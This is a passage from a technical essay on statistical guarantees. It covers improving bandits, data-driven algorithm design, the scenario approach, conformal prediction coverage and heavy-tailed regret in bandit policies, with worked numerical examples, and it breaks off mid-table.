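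Both bounds concern expected reward. Ravichandran points out that no policy for this problem can have a useful high-probability guarantee. Suppose that all arms but one go flat after 2T/k pulls. A policy can pull at most half the arms more than 2T/k times, so with probability at least 1/2 it does not get that far on the good arm and earns at most 4/k of the best reward. So if the instance is worst-case and only the policy's coin flips are random, a policy can have a bound on its average reward but not a typical-case bound with δ below 1/2.

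The straight-line policy does badly on some very easy instances. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum, Garicano and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with T pulls in total, where one arm gives a reward of 1 on every pull and each of the others gives t/T on its t-th pull until it goes flat at 1/2. Pulling every arm once would reveal the best. But the other arms each stay on the line for T/2 pulls, so the policy has time to try only two arms. With 100 arms, in at least 98% of runs it misses the best one and collects about a quarter of the reward it could have.

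Optimistic policies, which pull the arm with the highest plausible reward, find the best arm in this example. But in the worst case they can choose an arm that is worse than the best by a factor of order k. When all arms look alike, these policies divide their pulls equally, and a good arm may never get enough pulls to stand out. Ranking the two kinds of policy by their worst-case factors would favour the straight-line policy, even for someone whose instances all resembled the easy one.

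A policy can sometimes have most of both guarantees. Blum and colleagues combine the two approaches by spending up to half the pulls trying to prove which arm will have the highest final reward. An arm's current reward is a lower bound on its final reward, and extending its latest increase in a straight line gives an upper bound. The search ends if one arm's lower bound exceeds every other arm's upper bound. Otherwise the policy goes back to dropping arms that fall below a threshold, and the failed search weakens its worst-case guarantee by only a constant factor. The search is guaranteed to succeed when the proof needs at most T/2 pulls in total. Even the easy example does not meet this strict condition, because each ordinary arm alone would need more than T/2 pulls.

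### Learning the threshold from past instances

Another way to avoid excessive caution is to make the threshold stricter. Blum and colleagues replace the straight line with the curve (t/T)^α times the highest final reward, where α is between 0 and 1, and α = 1 gives the straight line. At α = 0.5, an arm must have reached half the highest final reward after a quarter of the time, rather than the quarter that the straight line requires.

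A made-up example shows how much the choice of α can matter. Suppose there are 1,000 arms. The good one gives a reward of √(t/T) on its t-th pull, and the others match it for the first T/1,000 pulls and then stay flat. With α = 1, the policy stays on each poor arm for about 3% of the total time, so it tries only about 32 arms and collects about 6% of the best reward on average. With α = 0.5, it drops each poor arm as soon as the reward goes flat, eventually finds the good one, and collects about 42%.

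In general, let β be the smallest exponent for which every arm satisfies

fᵢ(t) ≥ fᵢ(T) × (t/T)^β for all t up to T

When β is small, arms yield much of their final reward early. Blum and colleagues prove that, with k arms, any α between β and 1 gives an expected reward within a factor of order k^(α/(α+1)) of the best, and that no policy can improve on k^(β/(β+1)). With 1,000 arms and β = 0.5, the best possible factor is of order 10, compared with about 32 when β = 1.

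Setting α below β can leave a policy with almost no reward. If all arms start in a straight line, as in the needle-in-a-haystack instance, a policy with α = 0.5 drops each arm after one pull and soon runs out of arms. The straight-line policy would have earned at least a share of order 1/√k.

Someone who does not know β can choose α from records of similar problems. This is an example of data-driven algorithm design, in which a designer fixes a family of algorithms, runs them on past instances, and keeps the one with the lowest average loss. The method assumes that past and future instances are independent draws from the same distribution, which the designer need not know. For a loss between 0 and H, Blum and colleagues show that the number of past instances needed is of order

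(H/ε)² × (ln(kT) + ln(1/δ))

With probability at least 1 − δ over the past instances, the chosen α then has an expected loss within ε of the lowest in the family.

The number of past instances needed grows only logarithmically with the numbers of arms and pulls, because varying α produces a limited number of distinct policies. For a given instance and order of trying the arms, the policy's behaviour changes only at values of α where some arm's reward after some number of pulls exactly equals the threshold, and there are at most kT such values. With 22 arms, 44 pulls, δ = 0.05 and ε equal to a tenth of H, the formula gives about 990 past instances, times an unspecified constant. Making T a thousand times larger adds about 690, but halving ε quadruples the number.

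Blum and colleagues describe data-driven design as a way to do well on "typical" inputs, but this theorem is typical-case only over the past instances. For new instances it bounds an average, as does the guarantee of Majumdar and colleagues for robots. The earlier result for individual instances can give a typical-case guarantee. If 95% of instances have β below 0.5, then setting α = 0.5 guarantees a factor of order k^(1/3) on each of them, with no guarantee on the other 5%.

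In their experiment, the arms were 22 machine-learning methods, pulling an arm meant training that method on a larger sample, and the rewards were accuracies on 27 real datasets. They tried ten values of α on each dataset, with 200 random orders of the arms. The best α differed between datasets, but only a minority of datasets showed a clear trend. On most, the differences in reward were small compared with the statistical uncertainty, so tuning α would have gained little. They compared values of α separately on each dataset, so the experiment did not test whether a value learned from some datasets works on others. It also used far fewer datasets than the theorem requires for useful precision.

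### Specialised solvers

*Distribution-Aware Programming* (Koganti, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to computing time. Let C₀ be the lowest expected running time that a single solver can guarantee for every distribution in a family from which problems might come, and let C_known be the expected time that one can guarantee by choosing the solver after learning the distribution. The difference C₀ − C_known measures how much the guaranteed time increases when one must choose a general solver without knowing the distribution.

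For instance, suppose solver A takes 1 second per problem from one source and 100 seconds per problem from another, solver B does the reverse, and solver C takes 30 seconds on both. Then C₀ is 30 seconds, C_known is 1 second, and the cost of generality is 29 seconds per problem. If identifying the source and preparing the right solver takes ten hours of computing, the time saved exceeds those ten hours after 1,242 problems.

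Koganti and colleagues show that a learner who has seen m sample problems can guarantee an expected time of at most C_known + B√((ℓ + 1) ln 2 / (2m)), where B is the longest possible running time and ℓ is the maximum program length in bits. Their experiments used a language model to write specialised solvers, with 64 training problems for each of 21 distributions. At m = 64, the added term is below B only for programs of up to 183 bits, or about 23 characters, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for realistic programs. The evidence that the solvers generalise comes instead from tests on new problems. On problems from PACE, an algorithm competition, the solvers ran 75 to 125 times faster than competition entries on one task, and over 34,000 times faster on another. However, the specialised solvers accepted somewhat worse solutions, and the second task was from a track for exact solvers,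 so the running times are not fully comparable.

### Whether future instances resemble past ones

One objection is that data-driven design only replaces one difficulty with another. The designer no longer has to prepare for every instance, but has to assume that future instances will resemble past ones, and may have no good grounds for that assumption. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs this assumption as well as access to past instances. In the straight-line example, a policy tuned to arms that give their rewards early would collect almost nothing if the next instance had arms that rise steadily.

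The guarantee is conditional, as the objection says, but the condition can be fairly modest. Blum and colleagues imagine a firm that trains a new model every month and has records from January to June. They assume only that a good method of searching for settings will remain good, even if the best model or settings change between June and July. The firm can partly check this by tuning α on the first three months and testing it on the next three. A successful test would be evidence that the instances had not changed much so far, though they could still change in July.

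Worst-case guarantees have conditions too. The √k result covers every instance with diminishing returns, and without that restriction almost no guarantee is possible. An arm could give no reward for its first T/2 pulls and a reward of 1 on each pull after that, and no policy could distinguish it in time from arms that never give a reward. Real learning curves sometimes violate even the weaker condition that rewards never fall, as some in the experiment did. A designer who relies on the worst-case bound therefore also makes an assumption about future instances, though a much weaker one than assuming they come from the same distribution as past instances.

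The designer can also hedge against being wrong by tossing a fair coin before each new instance, using the tuned α on heads and α = 1 on tails. On any instance, the expected reward is at least half of what either policy would earn alone. In the made-up case with 1,000 arms, this gives about 24% of the best reward, compared with 42% for the tuned policy and 6% for α = 1. If the next instance has straight-line arms, the designer keeps half of the worst-case guarantee.

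## What a finite sample can guarantee about a new realisation

Data-driven algorithm design assumes that future realisations will come from the same distribution as past ones. Even if they do, the designer has seen only a finite sample, which may be unrepresentative. A guarantee about a new realisation therefore usually involves two probabilities, as in PAC learning. With probability at least 1 − β over the sample, the design fails on at most a share ε of new realisations. Here ε is the upper limit on the failure probability in a typical-case guarantee, and β is the upper limit on the probability of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the design fails more often than that.

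### The scenario approach

Control engineers often obtain such guarantees from the scenario approach. Calafiore (2016), in *On Repetitive Scenario Design*, describes the standard version. The designer draws N realisations q₁, …, q_N independently, then finds the cheapest design θ that meets the requirement f(θ, q) ≤ 0 on every one of them:

minimise c·θ, where f(θ, qᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N

The violation probability V(θ) is the chance that the chosen design misses the requirement on a new draw.

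Suppose a company is buying backup batteries for its weather stations and wants them to outlast at least 99% of power cuts. It buys enough capacity for the longest of N independent recorded power cuts. The batteries will fail in more than 1% of future cuts only if none of the recorded cuts was among the longest 1% of all cuts. That happens with probability 0.99ᴺ, which falls to one in a million at N = 1,375. The company does not need to know the distribution of power-cut lengths.

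A design with several variables can fit its sample more closely, so it needs more data. If the problem is convex and has n variables, at most n of the draws affect the solution, in the sense that dropping one of them would allow a cheaper design. The general theorem is

Pr[V(θ) > ε] ≤ Σ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to n − 1

The right side is the probability that fewer than n of N draws land in an event of probability ε. With one variable, it reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ, as in the battery problem. With ten variables, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the designer needs 3,260 draws. Calafiore also gives a simpler sufficient condition, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + n − 1), which requires 4,564 draws. The theorem holds for any distribution of q, and the bound is exact for problems where n draws always affect the solution.

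Raising the confidence level requires relatively few extra records, but guaranteeing a lower failure rate can require far more. In the battery problem, lowering β from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles the sample, to 2,750. Lowering ε to one in a million while keeping β at one in a million would take about 13.8 million recorded power cuts. Designers often set β as low as 10⁻¹² and treat the result as practically certain. But β covers only the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, not the risk that the future will be harsher than the period recorded.

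### Between robust and chance-constrained design

A robust design must meet the requirement on every possible realisation. A chance-constrained design has the lowest objective value among designs whose violation probability V(θ) is at most ε, and is usually very hard to compute. The scenario design has an objective value no higher than the robust design's and satisfies the chance constraint with high probability.

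Suppose that power cuts last one hour on average, with an exponential distribution capped at 12 hours. The robust battery lasts 12 hours and the chance-constrained one 4.6 hours. On average, the scenario battery based on 1,375 records lasts about 7.8 hours and fails in 0.07% of cuts, far fewer than the 1% the company was willing to accept. In exchange for the extra capacity, the company can be almost certain that the failure rate is below 1%.

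With more records, the company could get the same guarantee from a smaller battery. With 3,260 records, it can ignore the nine longest cuts and buy a battery that covers the tenth longest. This battery fails in more than 1% of future cuts only if at most nine of the recorded cuts were among the longest 1%, and the probability of that is the same binomial sum as for ten variables. The battery lasts about 5.8 hours on average.

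Calafiore proposes using fewer draws in each optimisation and checking the result. With 92 records, the battery has about a 60% chance of meeting the 1% limit. If the company could check V exactly, and start again with new records after each failure, it would need 1.7 attempts on average and would succeed within 23 attempts with probability above 1 − 10⁻⁹. In practice it can only estimate V by testing the battery on further records, so a bad design can pass by luck. The method is most useful when optimising against thousands of draws is slow, because testing a finished design on a new draw is much quicker.

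### Learned policies in new environments

A learned policy may have millions of parameters, in which case the general theorem would require an enormous sample even if the training problem were convex. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, avoid this by training the policy on one set of environments and testing it on another. The test set determines only one number, the guaranteed performance level, so a version of the one-variable bound applies however large the policy is.

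In one benchmark, a simulated drone has to reach a target without hitting obstacles, in wind conditions that vary between environments. Simulated flights give an estimated lower bound on its success probability in each of 300 test environments, and the lowest of these bounds is 71%. With 99% confidence, the policy's success probability is below 71% in at most 2.7% of new environments. This limit would have been 1.5% if the 300 probabilities had been known exactly, and the difference allows for errors in the estimates. The measured share of environments in which the policy fell below 71% was only 0.3%.

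Ignoring the worst few test environments may also make it possible to guarantee a higher success probability. Ignoring ten raised the limit to 7.5% and the measured share to 5.7%. The limit was therefore much closer to the measured share than when it depended on the single worst environment.

This guarantee is typical-case over environments, whereas the one by Majumdar and colleagues bounded the average cost over environments. Within each environment, this guarantee is still an average, so a drone with a 71% success probability in one environment fails on 29% of its flights there.

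In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) study systems with unknown dynamics that should stay within a safe region. They guarantee, with high confidence over the sample, that from at least a stated share of the states in the region, the system has at least a stated probability of remaining there at the next step. They measure this share by volume, not by how often the system visits the states. A system that spends most of its time in a small part of the region could therefore satisfy the guarantee while being in an uncovered state at most steps.

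Wu and colleagues also question an earlier analysis that used the same β at several stages. If each of 100 inferences has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails can be up to one in 10,000. Dividing β among the inferences keeps this overall chance to at most β. In the battery problem, this would raise the number of records needed for each inference only from 1,375 to 1,833.

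All of these results require independent draws from the distribution that the design will face, and such draws can be hard to obtain. In *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026) store a controller's past prediction errors and redraw from them at random. In simulations of a Boeing 747 and a two-tank system, their controller broke its limits much less often than the standard version. However, redrawing cannot produce kinds of error that were never stored, and the controller's actions may affect which errors occur.

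### Properties that the designer checks afterwards

A designer may also want to know how often a new draw will have a property that played no part in the design, such as a cost well below the guaranteed limit. The fraction of the original draws with this property could be too optimistic an estimate, because the designer fitted the design to those draws. New test data would avoid this but may be expensive. Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, show how to get a valid bound from the original draws.

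A bound on how often a design will fail for new parameter values can depend on how many of the sampled draws are needed to reproduce the design. One example uses 2,000 draws of seven uncertain parameters to design a controller for an aircraft's sideways motion. Four of these draws would have been enough to produce the same controller. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁷, the cost will therefore exceed 12.04 for at most 1.53% of new parameter values. A bound based on the optimisation's 18 free variables would have been about 2.5%.

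The same draws can also be used to bound how often the cost will exceed 9.63, which is 80% of the original limit. On 71 of the 2,000 draws, or 3.6%, a condition that ensures the cost stays below this level does not hold. Getting a valid bound means treating the controller and this count as a single result. At most 75 draws are enough to reproduce both: the four that determine the controller and the 71 that make up the count. For 75 draws, the theorem limits the share of new parameter values with a cost above 9.63 to 6.94%, about twice the observed 3.6%. By applying the method to different cost levels, a designer can learn about the whole distribution of costs, including part of its tail.

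### What "90% coverage" can mean

Conformal prediction gives similar guarantees for prediction intervals. Suppose a doctor predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure and wants to add a margin of error. In split conformal prediction, she fits any model to one group of past patients. She then measures its absolute errors on n other patients, the calibration set, and ranks them from smallest to largest. For a coverage of 1 − ε, her margin is the error whose rank is (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 calibration patients and a target of 90%, this is the 90th smallest error. The margin is the only number she chooses using the calibration set, and she ignores the nine largest errors, as the company with more records ignored the nine longest power cuts.

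"90% coverage" can describe the average over calibration sets and patients, the coverage for the calibration set actually drawn, or the chance of coverage for each patient. The average is the easiest to guarantee. If the new patient comes from the same distribution as the 99 calibration patients, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It is within the margin if its rank is 90 or lower, so the probability of coverage is 90%, or slightly more if there are ties. This is true however bad the model is, because a bad model leads to a wide margin.

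The doctor will use one calibration set for many patients, however, so she may care more about the coverage that this particular set gives. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, show that for independent draws without ties, and when (1 − ε)(n + 1) is a whole number,

coverage for the sample drawn ~ Beta((1 − ε)(n + 1), ε(n + 1))

With 99 calibration patients, coverage across calibration sets follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, which has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. About 46% of calibration sets give less than 90% coverage, and 6% give less than 85%. With 999 patients, the standard deviation falls to about 0.01.

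A slightly larger margin protects against an unlucky calibration set. If the doctor uses the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th, 97% of calibration sets give at least 90% coverage. This is a two-level guarantee with ε = 0.1 and β = 0.03. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2023) traces such guarantees to Wilks and Wald's work on tolerance limits in the 1940s.

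Full conformal prediction uses every past patient both to fit the model and to set the margin. It usually gives narrower intervals with the same average coverage, but without further assumptions it doesn't guarantee coverage for the particular sample drawn. Bian and Barber prove that with some fitting algorithms and a large enough sample, coverage averages 90% but is almost zero for nearly 10% of samples and almost complete for the rest.

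Angelopoulos and colleagues give a simple construction with the same effect. It assigns each patient a number based on their features, and whether the intervals fail depends on the sum of these numbers over the whole sample. An unlucky sum makes the intervals fail for every future patient. With 10,000 past patients, this happens for at least about 7% of samples. The result rules out a guarantee for all possible rules, but nobody would use this rule in practice, and Angelopoulos and colleagues note that ordinary rules will often do better.

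### Why coverage at every point is impossible

Even a good calibration set can give very uneven coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, point out that a doctor's intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still have the promised coverage on average. For example, if 5% of patients are under 25 and the intervals cover 95% of the others, average coverage is still just above 90%. They note that each patient would reasonably want an interval accurate for their own circumstances.

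Vovk proved, as did Lei and Wasserman, that a method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible combination of features, under all distributions, only if its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every combination that has probability zero. With continuous measurements such as weight, every exact combination has probability zero.

The proof relies on a sample containing almost no information about very small groups. Take a patient and the people most similar to her, who together make up a millionth of the population, and compare the actual distribution with one that differs only within this group, where outcomes are spread evenly over a range of length M. A sample of 1,000 patients contains nobody from the group with probability above 99.9%. The doctor will therefore nearly always see the same data, and give the patient the same interval, under either distribution. Under the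 alternative, 90% coverage requires an expected length of at least 0.9M, so under the actual distribution the expected length must be at least 0.899M. Since M can be as large as we like, the expected length must be infinite.

A method that gives each patient the whole number line with probability 90%, and an empty interval otherwise, meets the requirement of 90% coverage at each value of the features, but it is useless. Doing better requires an assumption about the distribution. For example, if outcomes change smoothly with the features, then similar patients provide information about each other, and coverage at each value can approach 90% as the sample grows.

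### When the failures fall on one group

A more modest aim is to have coverage of 1 − ε on average within every group that makes up at least a share s of the population. Raising overall coverage to 1 − sε achieves this, because even if all the failures fell on one group of share s, they would affect at most a share ε of its members. To give every tenth of the population 95% coverage, the doctor would need 99.5% coverage overall. If the errors are normally distributed, this makes the intervals 43% wider than they would be at 95% overall coverage. She would also need at least 199 calibration patients, since with fewer the method gives an infinite interval.

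Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do substantially better than this if a group can be any set of feature values. But if the doctor names a few groups in advance, a simple modification of conformal prediction achieves the target within each one, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain. For example, she can calibrate the margin separately for each group.

A made-up example shows how much this can change. Suppose that 10% of patients are under 25, and that prediction errors have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg for them and 5 mmHg for everyone else. With a large calibration set, the results are:

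| | Margin, under 25 | Coverage, under 25 | Margin, 25 and over | Coverage, 25 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One margin for everyone | ±9.7 | 48% | ±9.7 | 95% |
| Separate margins | ±24.7 | 90% | ±8.2 | 90% |

Overall coverage is 90% in both cases, and the average margin rises only from 9.7 to 9.9. But with a single margin, about half the intervals for young patients are wrong. A 20-year-old knows her age, so the 48% figure is more relevant to her than the 90%. The overall coverage may be enough for a hospital that only wants to predict how many patients in total will have an unexpected result.

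The scenario approach has the same weakness. The 1% of power cuts that outlast the battery could all happen at one mountain station. The company could choose a separate battery for that station using only the station's own records, but it would need 1,375 such records for the same guarantee.

Separate calibration gives the intervals for young patients their stated coverage on average, but it does not make the predictions more accurate. A margin of ±24.7 mmHg may be too wide to help in choosing a treatment. If a group has only 19 calibration patients, the standard deviation of its coverage is 6.5 percentage points, and if it has fewer than nine, the 90% interval is infinite.

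Patients may also belong to several groups at once, such as people under 25 and people with diabetes. Barber and colleagues calculate a margin for each large enough group that a patient belongs to, and use the widest. This achieves the target coverage in every such group. The intervals are close to the narrowest of their kind only if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. The collection's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its groups can divide in every possible way, measures its complexity. For groups on one side of a straight cut through three measurements, it is four, which is manageable with a few thousand patients unless the groups are very small. If the groups can divide almost any 2n + 2 patients in every possible way, where n is the sample size, the doctor can again do essentially no better than raise overall coverage.

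Coverage within a group is still an average over its members, so it can be much lower for some of them. The doctor can subdivide the groups only by features she has recorded. If an untested gene causes the bad predictions and 5% of patients in each age group carry it, the carriers could have 0% coverage while every age group has 90%.

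## Large losses on rare realisations in bandit problems

The guarantees for finite samples limit how often a design fails, but not how large the loss is when it does. For bandit problems, researchers have worked out how large the losses on atypical realisations are and what must be given up to make them rarer. In the standard bandit problem, which is simpler than the one with improving arms, each of K arms has a fixed but unknown reward distribution, and every pull gives an independent draw from it. A clinical trial that assigns each new patient to one of several drugs can take this form.

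Regret compares the policy with one that always pulls the arm with the highest mean. If arm i's mean is Δᵢ below the highest, and the policy pulls it Nᵢ(T) times in T pulls, then

R(T) = Σ Δᵢ × Nᵢ(T), summed over the arms

This counts only differences between means, not lucky or unlucky rewards, so it is never negative. It still varies between runs on the same arms, because the rewards affect which arms the policy pulls next.

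### Two kinds of policy and a lower bound

A policy that always pulled the arm with the best average so far could settle on a poor arm after a few unlucky draws from a good one. Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) policies reduce this risk by adding a bonus to each arm's average and pulling the arm with the highest total, called its index. For normally distributed rewards with variance σ², a common index is

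average reward so far + σ√(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of pulls so far and n is the number of pulls of this arm. The bonus shrinks when the policy pulls the arm and grows slowly while it pulls others. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, starts from a prior over each arm's mean and updates it as rewards come in. Before each pull, it draws one possible mean for every arm from the updated distributions, then pulls the arm with the highest draw.

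Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that expected regret must grow at least in proportion to ln T for any consistent policy. A policy is consistent if, whatever the arms' means, the expected number of pulls of each inferior arm grows more slowly than any power of T. This condition excludes policies such as always pulling arm 1, which has no regret if arm 1 happens to be the best. For a consistent policy and large T, the bound is approximately

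E[Nᵢ(T)] ≥ ln T / d(μᵢ, μ*)

Here μᵢ is the mean of arm i, μ* is the highest mean, and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly draws from arm i build up evidence that its mean is not μ*. For normal rewards, d is Δᵢ²/(2σ²).

The logarithm arises because wrongly abandoning the best arm can lose an amount of reward proportional to T, so the policy has to reduce the probability of this mistake to about 1/T. After n pulls, the probability that an arm with mean μ* would have looked as poor as arm i is roughly e^(−nd). Reducing it to 1/T therefore takes ln T / d pulls.

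Suppose two arms have normal rewards with variance 1 and means of 0.5 and 0. With 10,000 pulls, the Lai–Robbins formula gives an expected regret of about 37, whereas always pulling the worse arm would give 5,000. Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, a version of UCB that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to set the exploration bonus, both achieve the lowest possible growth rate of expected regret.

### Typical runs and the tail

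In a typical run of these policies, regret is close to its average. For normal rewards, R(T) / ln T approaches a constant as T grows, and the fluctuations around it are approximately normal. In the example, regret would be about 37 with a standard deviation of 17. If the normal approximation held in the tail, a regret of 1,000 would be 56 standard deviations above the mean and practically impossible.

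The true tail is much heavier. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that for any policy that attains the Lai–Robbins bound, and for most continuous reward distributions,

Pr[R(T) > x] ≈ 1/x

for x from any small power of T up to a fixed fraction of T. The approximation is on a logarithmic scale, so it gives the power of x but leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Since expected regret is of order ln T, Markov's inequality already implies that regret proportional to T has a probability of at most order ln T / T. The theorem shows that the tail is about as heavy as this limit allows, and that this is true for every set of arms in the class, not only for the hardest.

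These rare losses barely affect average regret. In the example with a million pulls, typical regret is about 55, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing 500,000 would add only 0.5 to the mean. For p above 1, however, Fan and Glynn show that the mean of R(T)ᵖ grows at least roughly as fast as Tᵖ⁻¹, because a loss proportional to T has a probability of about 1/T. Without these losses, we would expect it to grow only as a power of ln T.

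### How the best arm gets lost

Large regret usually begins when the best arm gives low rewards in its first few pulls. The policy then pulls that arm so rarely that its underestimate of the arm can last for the rest of the run.

In a two-armed bandit, one arm gives 1 with probability 0.5 and the other gives 1 with probability 0.4; both otherwise give 0. If the first n pulls of the better arm all give 0, its KL-UCB index at time t is 1 − t^(−1/n). The index does not reach 0.4 until t is about (1/0.6)ⁿ, which is 165 for n = 10 and 2,127 for n = 15. Each further zero increases this time by two-thirds. After 17 zeros, the better arm's index is still only 0.394 at t = 5,000, while the worse arm's index will normally be above 0.4, so the policy will normally pull the better arm at most 17 times in 5,000. The probability that the better arm's first 17 pulls all give 0 is one in 131,072.

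The same reasoning gives the general exponent. Suppose the best arm, with mean μ₁, at first performs like an arm with a mean z below the second-best mean μ₂. The policy will pull it only about ln T / d(z, μ₂) times, and the probability of such poor rewards over that many pulls is about

T^(−d(z, μ₁) / d(z, μ₂))

For normal rewards, the ratio in the exponent is ((μ₁ − z)/(μ₂ − z))², which approaches 1 as z falls. With μ₁ = 0.5 and μ₂ = 0, the ratio is 4 at z = −0.5 and 1.21 at z = −5. A large loss is therefore most likely to come from a very short run of extremely bad rewards.

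When rewards are 0 or 1, the lower bound on rewards keeps the tail exponent above 1, which makes the tail lighter. The exponent is 1.36 for success rates of 0.5 and 0.4, but only 1.03 for rates of 0.41 and 0.4. Fan and Glynn prove that it always approaches 1 as the best two arms become more alike.

Overestimating a bad arm is much less dangerous than underestimating a good one. The policy keeps pulling the overestimated arm, and the new rewards soon correct the estimate. For the mistake to last, the arm would have to yield unusually high rewards over a number of pulls proportional to T, which has an exponentially small probability. When the policy underestimates a good arm, it pulls that arm less often and so collects less of the data that could correct the error. Fan and Glynn prove that in runs with large regret, the estimated means of the heavily used inferior arms are almost certainly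 close to the truth, so a check of only the arm in use would show it performing as predicted.

### When the reward model is wrong

The probability of 1/T depends on the policy having the right model of the rewards. Suppose the designer assumes a variance of σ² when the true variance is σ₀². The policy stops pulling an arm after rewards so bad that a good arm would produce them with probability of only about 1/T under the assumed variance. Under the true variance, the probability of the same rewards is about T^(−σ²/σ₀²). Fan and Glynn prove that this is the correct exponent for KL-UCB with normal rewards. If the designer assumes a variance of 1 and T is one million, then, ignoring constants:

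| True variance | Tail exponent | Probability of regret proportional to T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 in 32 |

Expected regret then grows at least roughly as T^(1 − σ²/σ₀²), which is √T when the true variance is twice the assumed one. Even a slight underestimate of the variance makes expected regret grow as a power of T, though the power may be too small to matter much in practice. If the true variance is 1.1 times the assumed one, the growth rate is T^0.09, which, ignoring constants, does not overtake ln T until T exceeds 10¹⁷.

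A policy can also fail because it treats rewards as independent when bad ones tend to come in runs. In one example, the best arm succeeds 80% of the time and the next best 70%. If the best arm's rewards are independent, the exponent is 1.34. If its success rate is 87.5% after a success but only 50% after a failure, the overall rate is still 80%, but the exponent falls to 0.58. Over 10,000 pulls, this raises the probability of very large regret from about one in 230,000 to one in 210, again ignoring constants, even though the designer would have the right success rates in both cases.

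Fan and Glynn checked these exponents in simulations with two arms. They ran KL-UCB with an assumed variance of 1 on normal arms with means of 0.1 and 0, and true variances from 1 to 4. The probability of pulling the worse arm at least 80% of the time fell with T at close to the predicted rate in each case. Simulations with correlated rewards and with 0–1 rewards, the latter over 3,400 to 10,000 pulls, also agreed with the theory. This suggests that the formulas are useful at realistic horizons, although the means differed by only about 0.1 and no test used real data.

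### The price of a steeper tail

A small change to KL-UCB makes the regret tail lighter. For some b > 0, Fan and Glynn divide d by 1 + b in the rule that sets the bonus, so the policy explores inferior arms about 1 + b times as much. The probability of regret above x then falls at least as fast as x^(−(1+b)), on the same logarithmic scale. In simulations with b between 0 and 0.75, the exponents were close to 1 + b.

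Expected regret also rises by a factor of 1 + b. No policy that achieves the steeper tail in every environment of the class can avoid this increase. In the example with two normal arms and 10,000 pulls, setting b = 1 would raise typical regret from about 37 to 74 and lower the probability of regret in the thousands from roughly one in 10,000 to one in 100 million. A designer who looked only at average and typical regret would prefer the original policy and would not notice how little extra regret it takes to make the tail lighter.

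The extra exploration also protects against errors in the model. With b = 1, expected regret stays logarithmic even if the true variance is twice the assumed one. Fan and Glynn have no proof that the change works for normal rewards with correlation between successive draws, but in simulations it produced the intended exponent of about 1.1. At the highest correlation they tried, 0.45, this took 2.9 times as much exploration.

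### Exponentially small tails

Increasing b makes the exponent larger, but the tail still falls only as a power of x. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, show that policies with logarithmic expected regret on every instance cannot avoid a power-law tail. On some instances, the probability that such a policy has regret proportional to T is at least some power of 1/T. More generally, for any β > 0, no consistent policy can make this probability fall as fast as e^(−T^β) on all instances.

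Policies that instead aim for low worst-case expected regret over all instances can have exponentially small tails. Logarithmic regret is proportional to 1/Δ, so it can be large when the gap Δ between the arms is small. At the hardest gap, about 1/√T, every policy has expected regret of at least order √T. Simchi-Levi and colleagues give a policy that achieves this rate up to a logarithmic factor and incurs regret proportional to T with probability of order e^(−c√T), for some constant c. They also prove that the tail of a policy with the √T rate cannot fall at a faster exponential rate.

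Their policy differs from standard ones only in its bonus term:

standard bonus: σ√(η ln T / n)

new bonus: σ√(η T ln T) / n

where η is a tuning parameter. The new bonus is √(T/n) times as large, so the policy explores much more at the beginning, but it shrinks faster as n grows.

The effect is easiest to see in successive elimination, a policy that pulls all remaining arms in turn and drops an arm when its average plus bonus is below another's average minus bonus. With the new bonus, the policy drops an arm when its total reward is behind another's by 2σ√(η T ln T), however many times it has pulled them, and a few unlucky pulls at the start cannot produce a gap that large.

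In the example with means of 0.5 and 0, T = 10,000 and η = 1, the required lead with the new bonus is 607. The probability that the worse arm ever gains this lead is at most e⁻³⁰³. With the standard bonus, the policy can drop the better arm after pulling each arm once if the better arm's reward is 6.1 lower. The probability of this is about one in 600,000, but it rises to 1% if the rewards have a standard deviation of 2 instead of the assumed 1. At that higher standard deviation, the probability of dropping the better arm with the new bonus is still at most e⁻⁷⁶.

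But the new bonus also delays dropping the worse arm, which raises typical regret to about 607, compared with 74 for the standard bonus. Reducing η to 0.01 lowers the new bonus's typical regret to 61 and keeps the failure probability below e⁻³⁰. With the same η, the standard bonus would have a 22% chance of dropping the better arm after one pull of each arm. Over longer horizons, however, the √T growth leads to much higher regret. With a million pulls, the new policy with η = 0.01 has typical regret of about 743, compared with 110 for the standard policy with η = 1.

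Simchi-Levi and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations. One simulation used four arms with means of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and a noise standard deviation of 1. They ran each policy 5,000 times, with 500 pulls per run, and varied κ = σ√η, which for Thompson sampling was the assumed standard deviation. Always pulling the best arm would give an average total reward of 400 per run.

| Policy | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.2 | κ = 0.4 | κ = 0.8 |
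|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard UCB | 339 | 349 | 360 | 369 |
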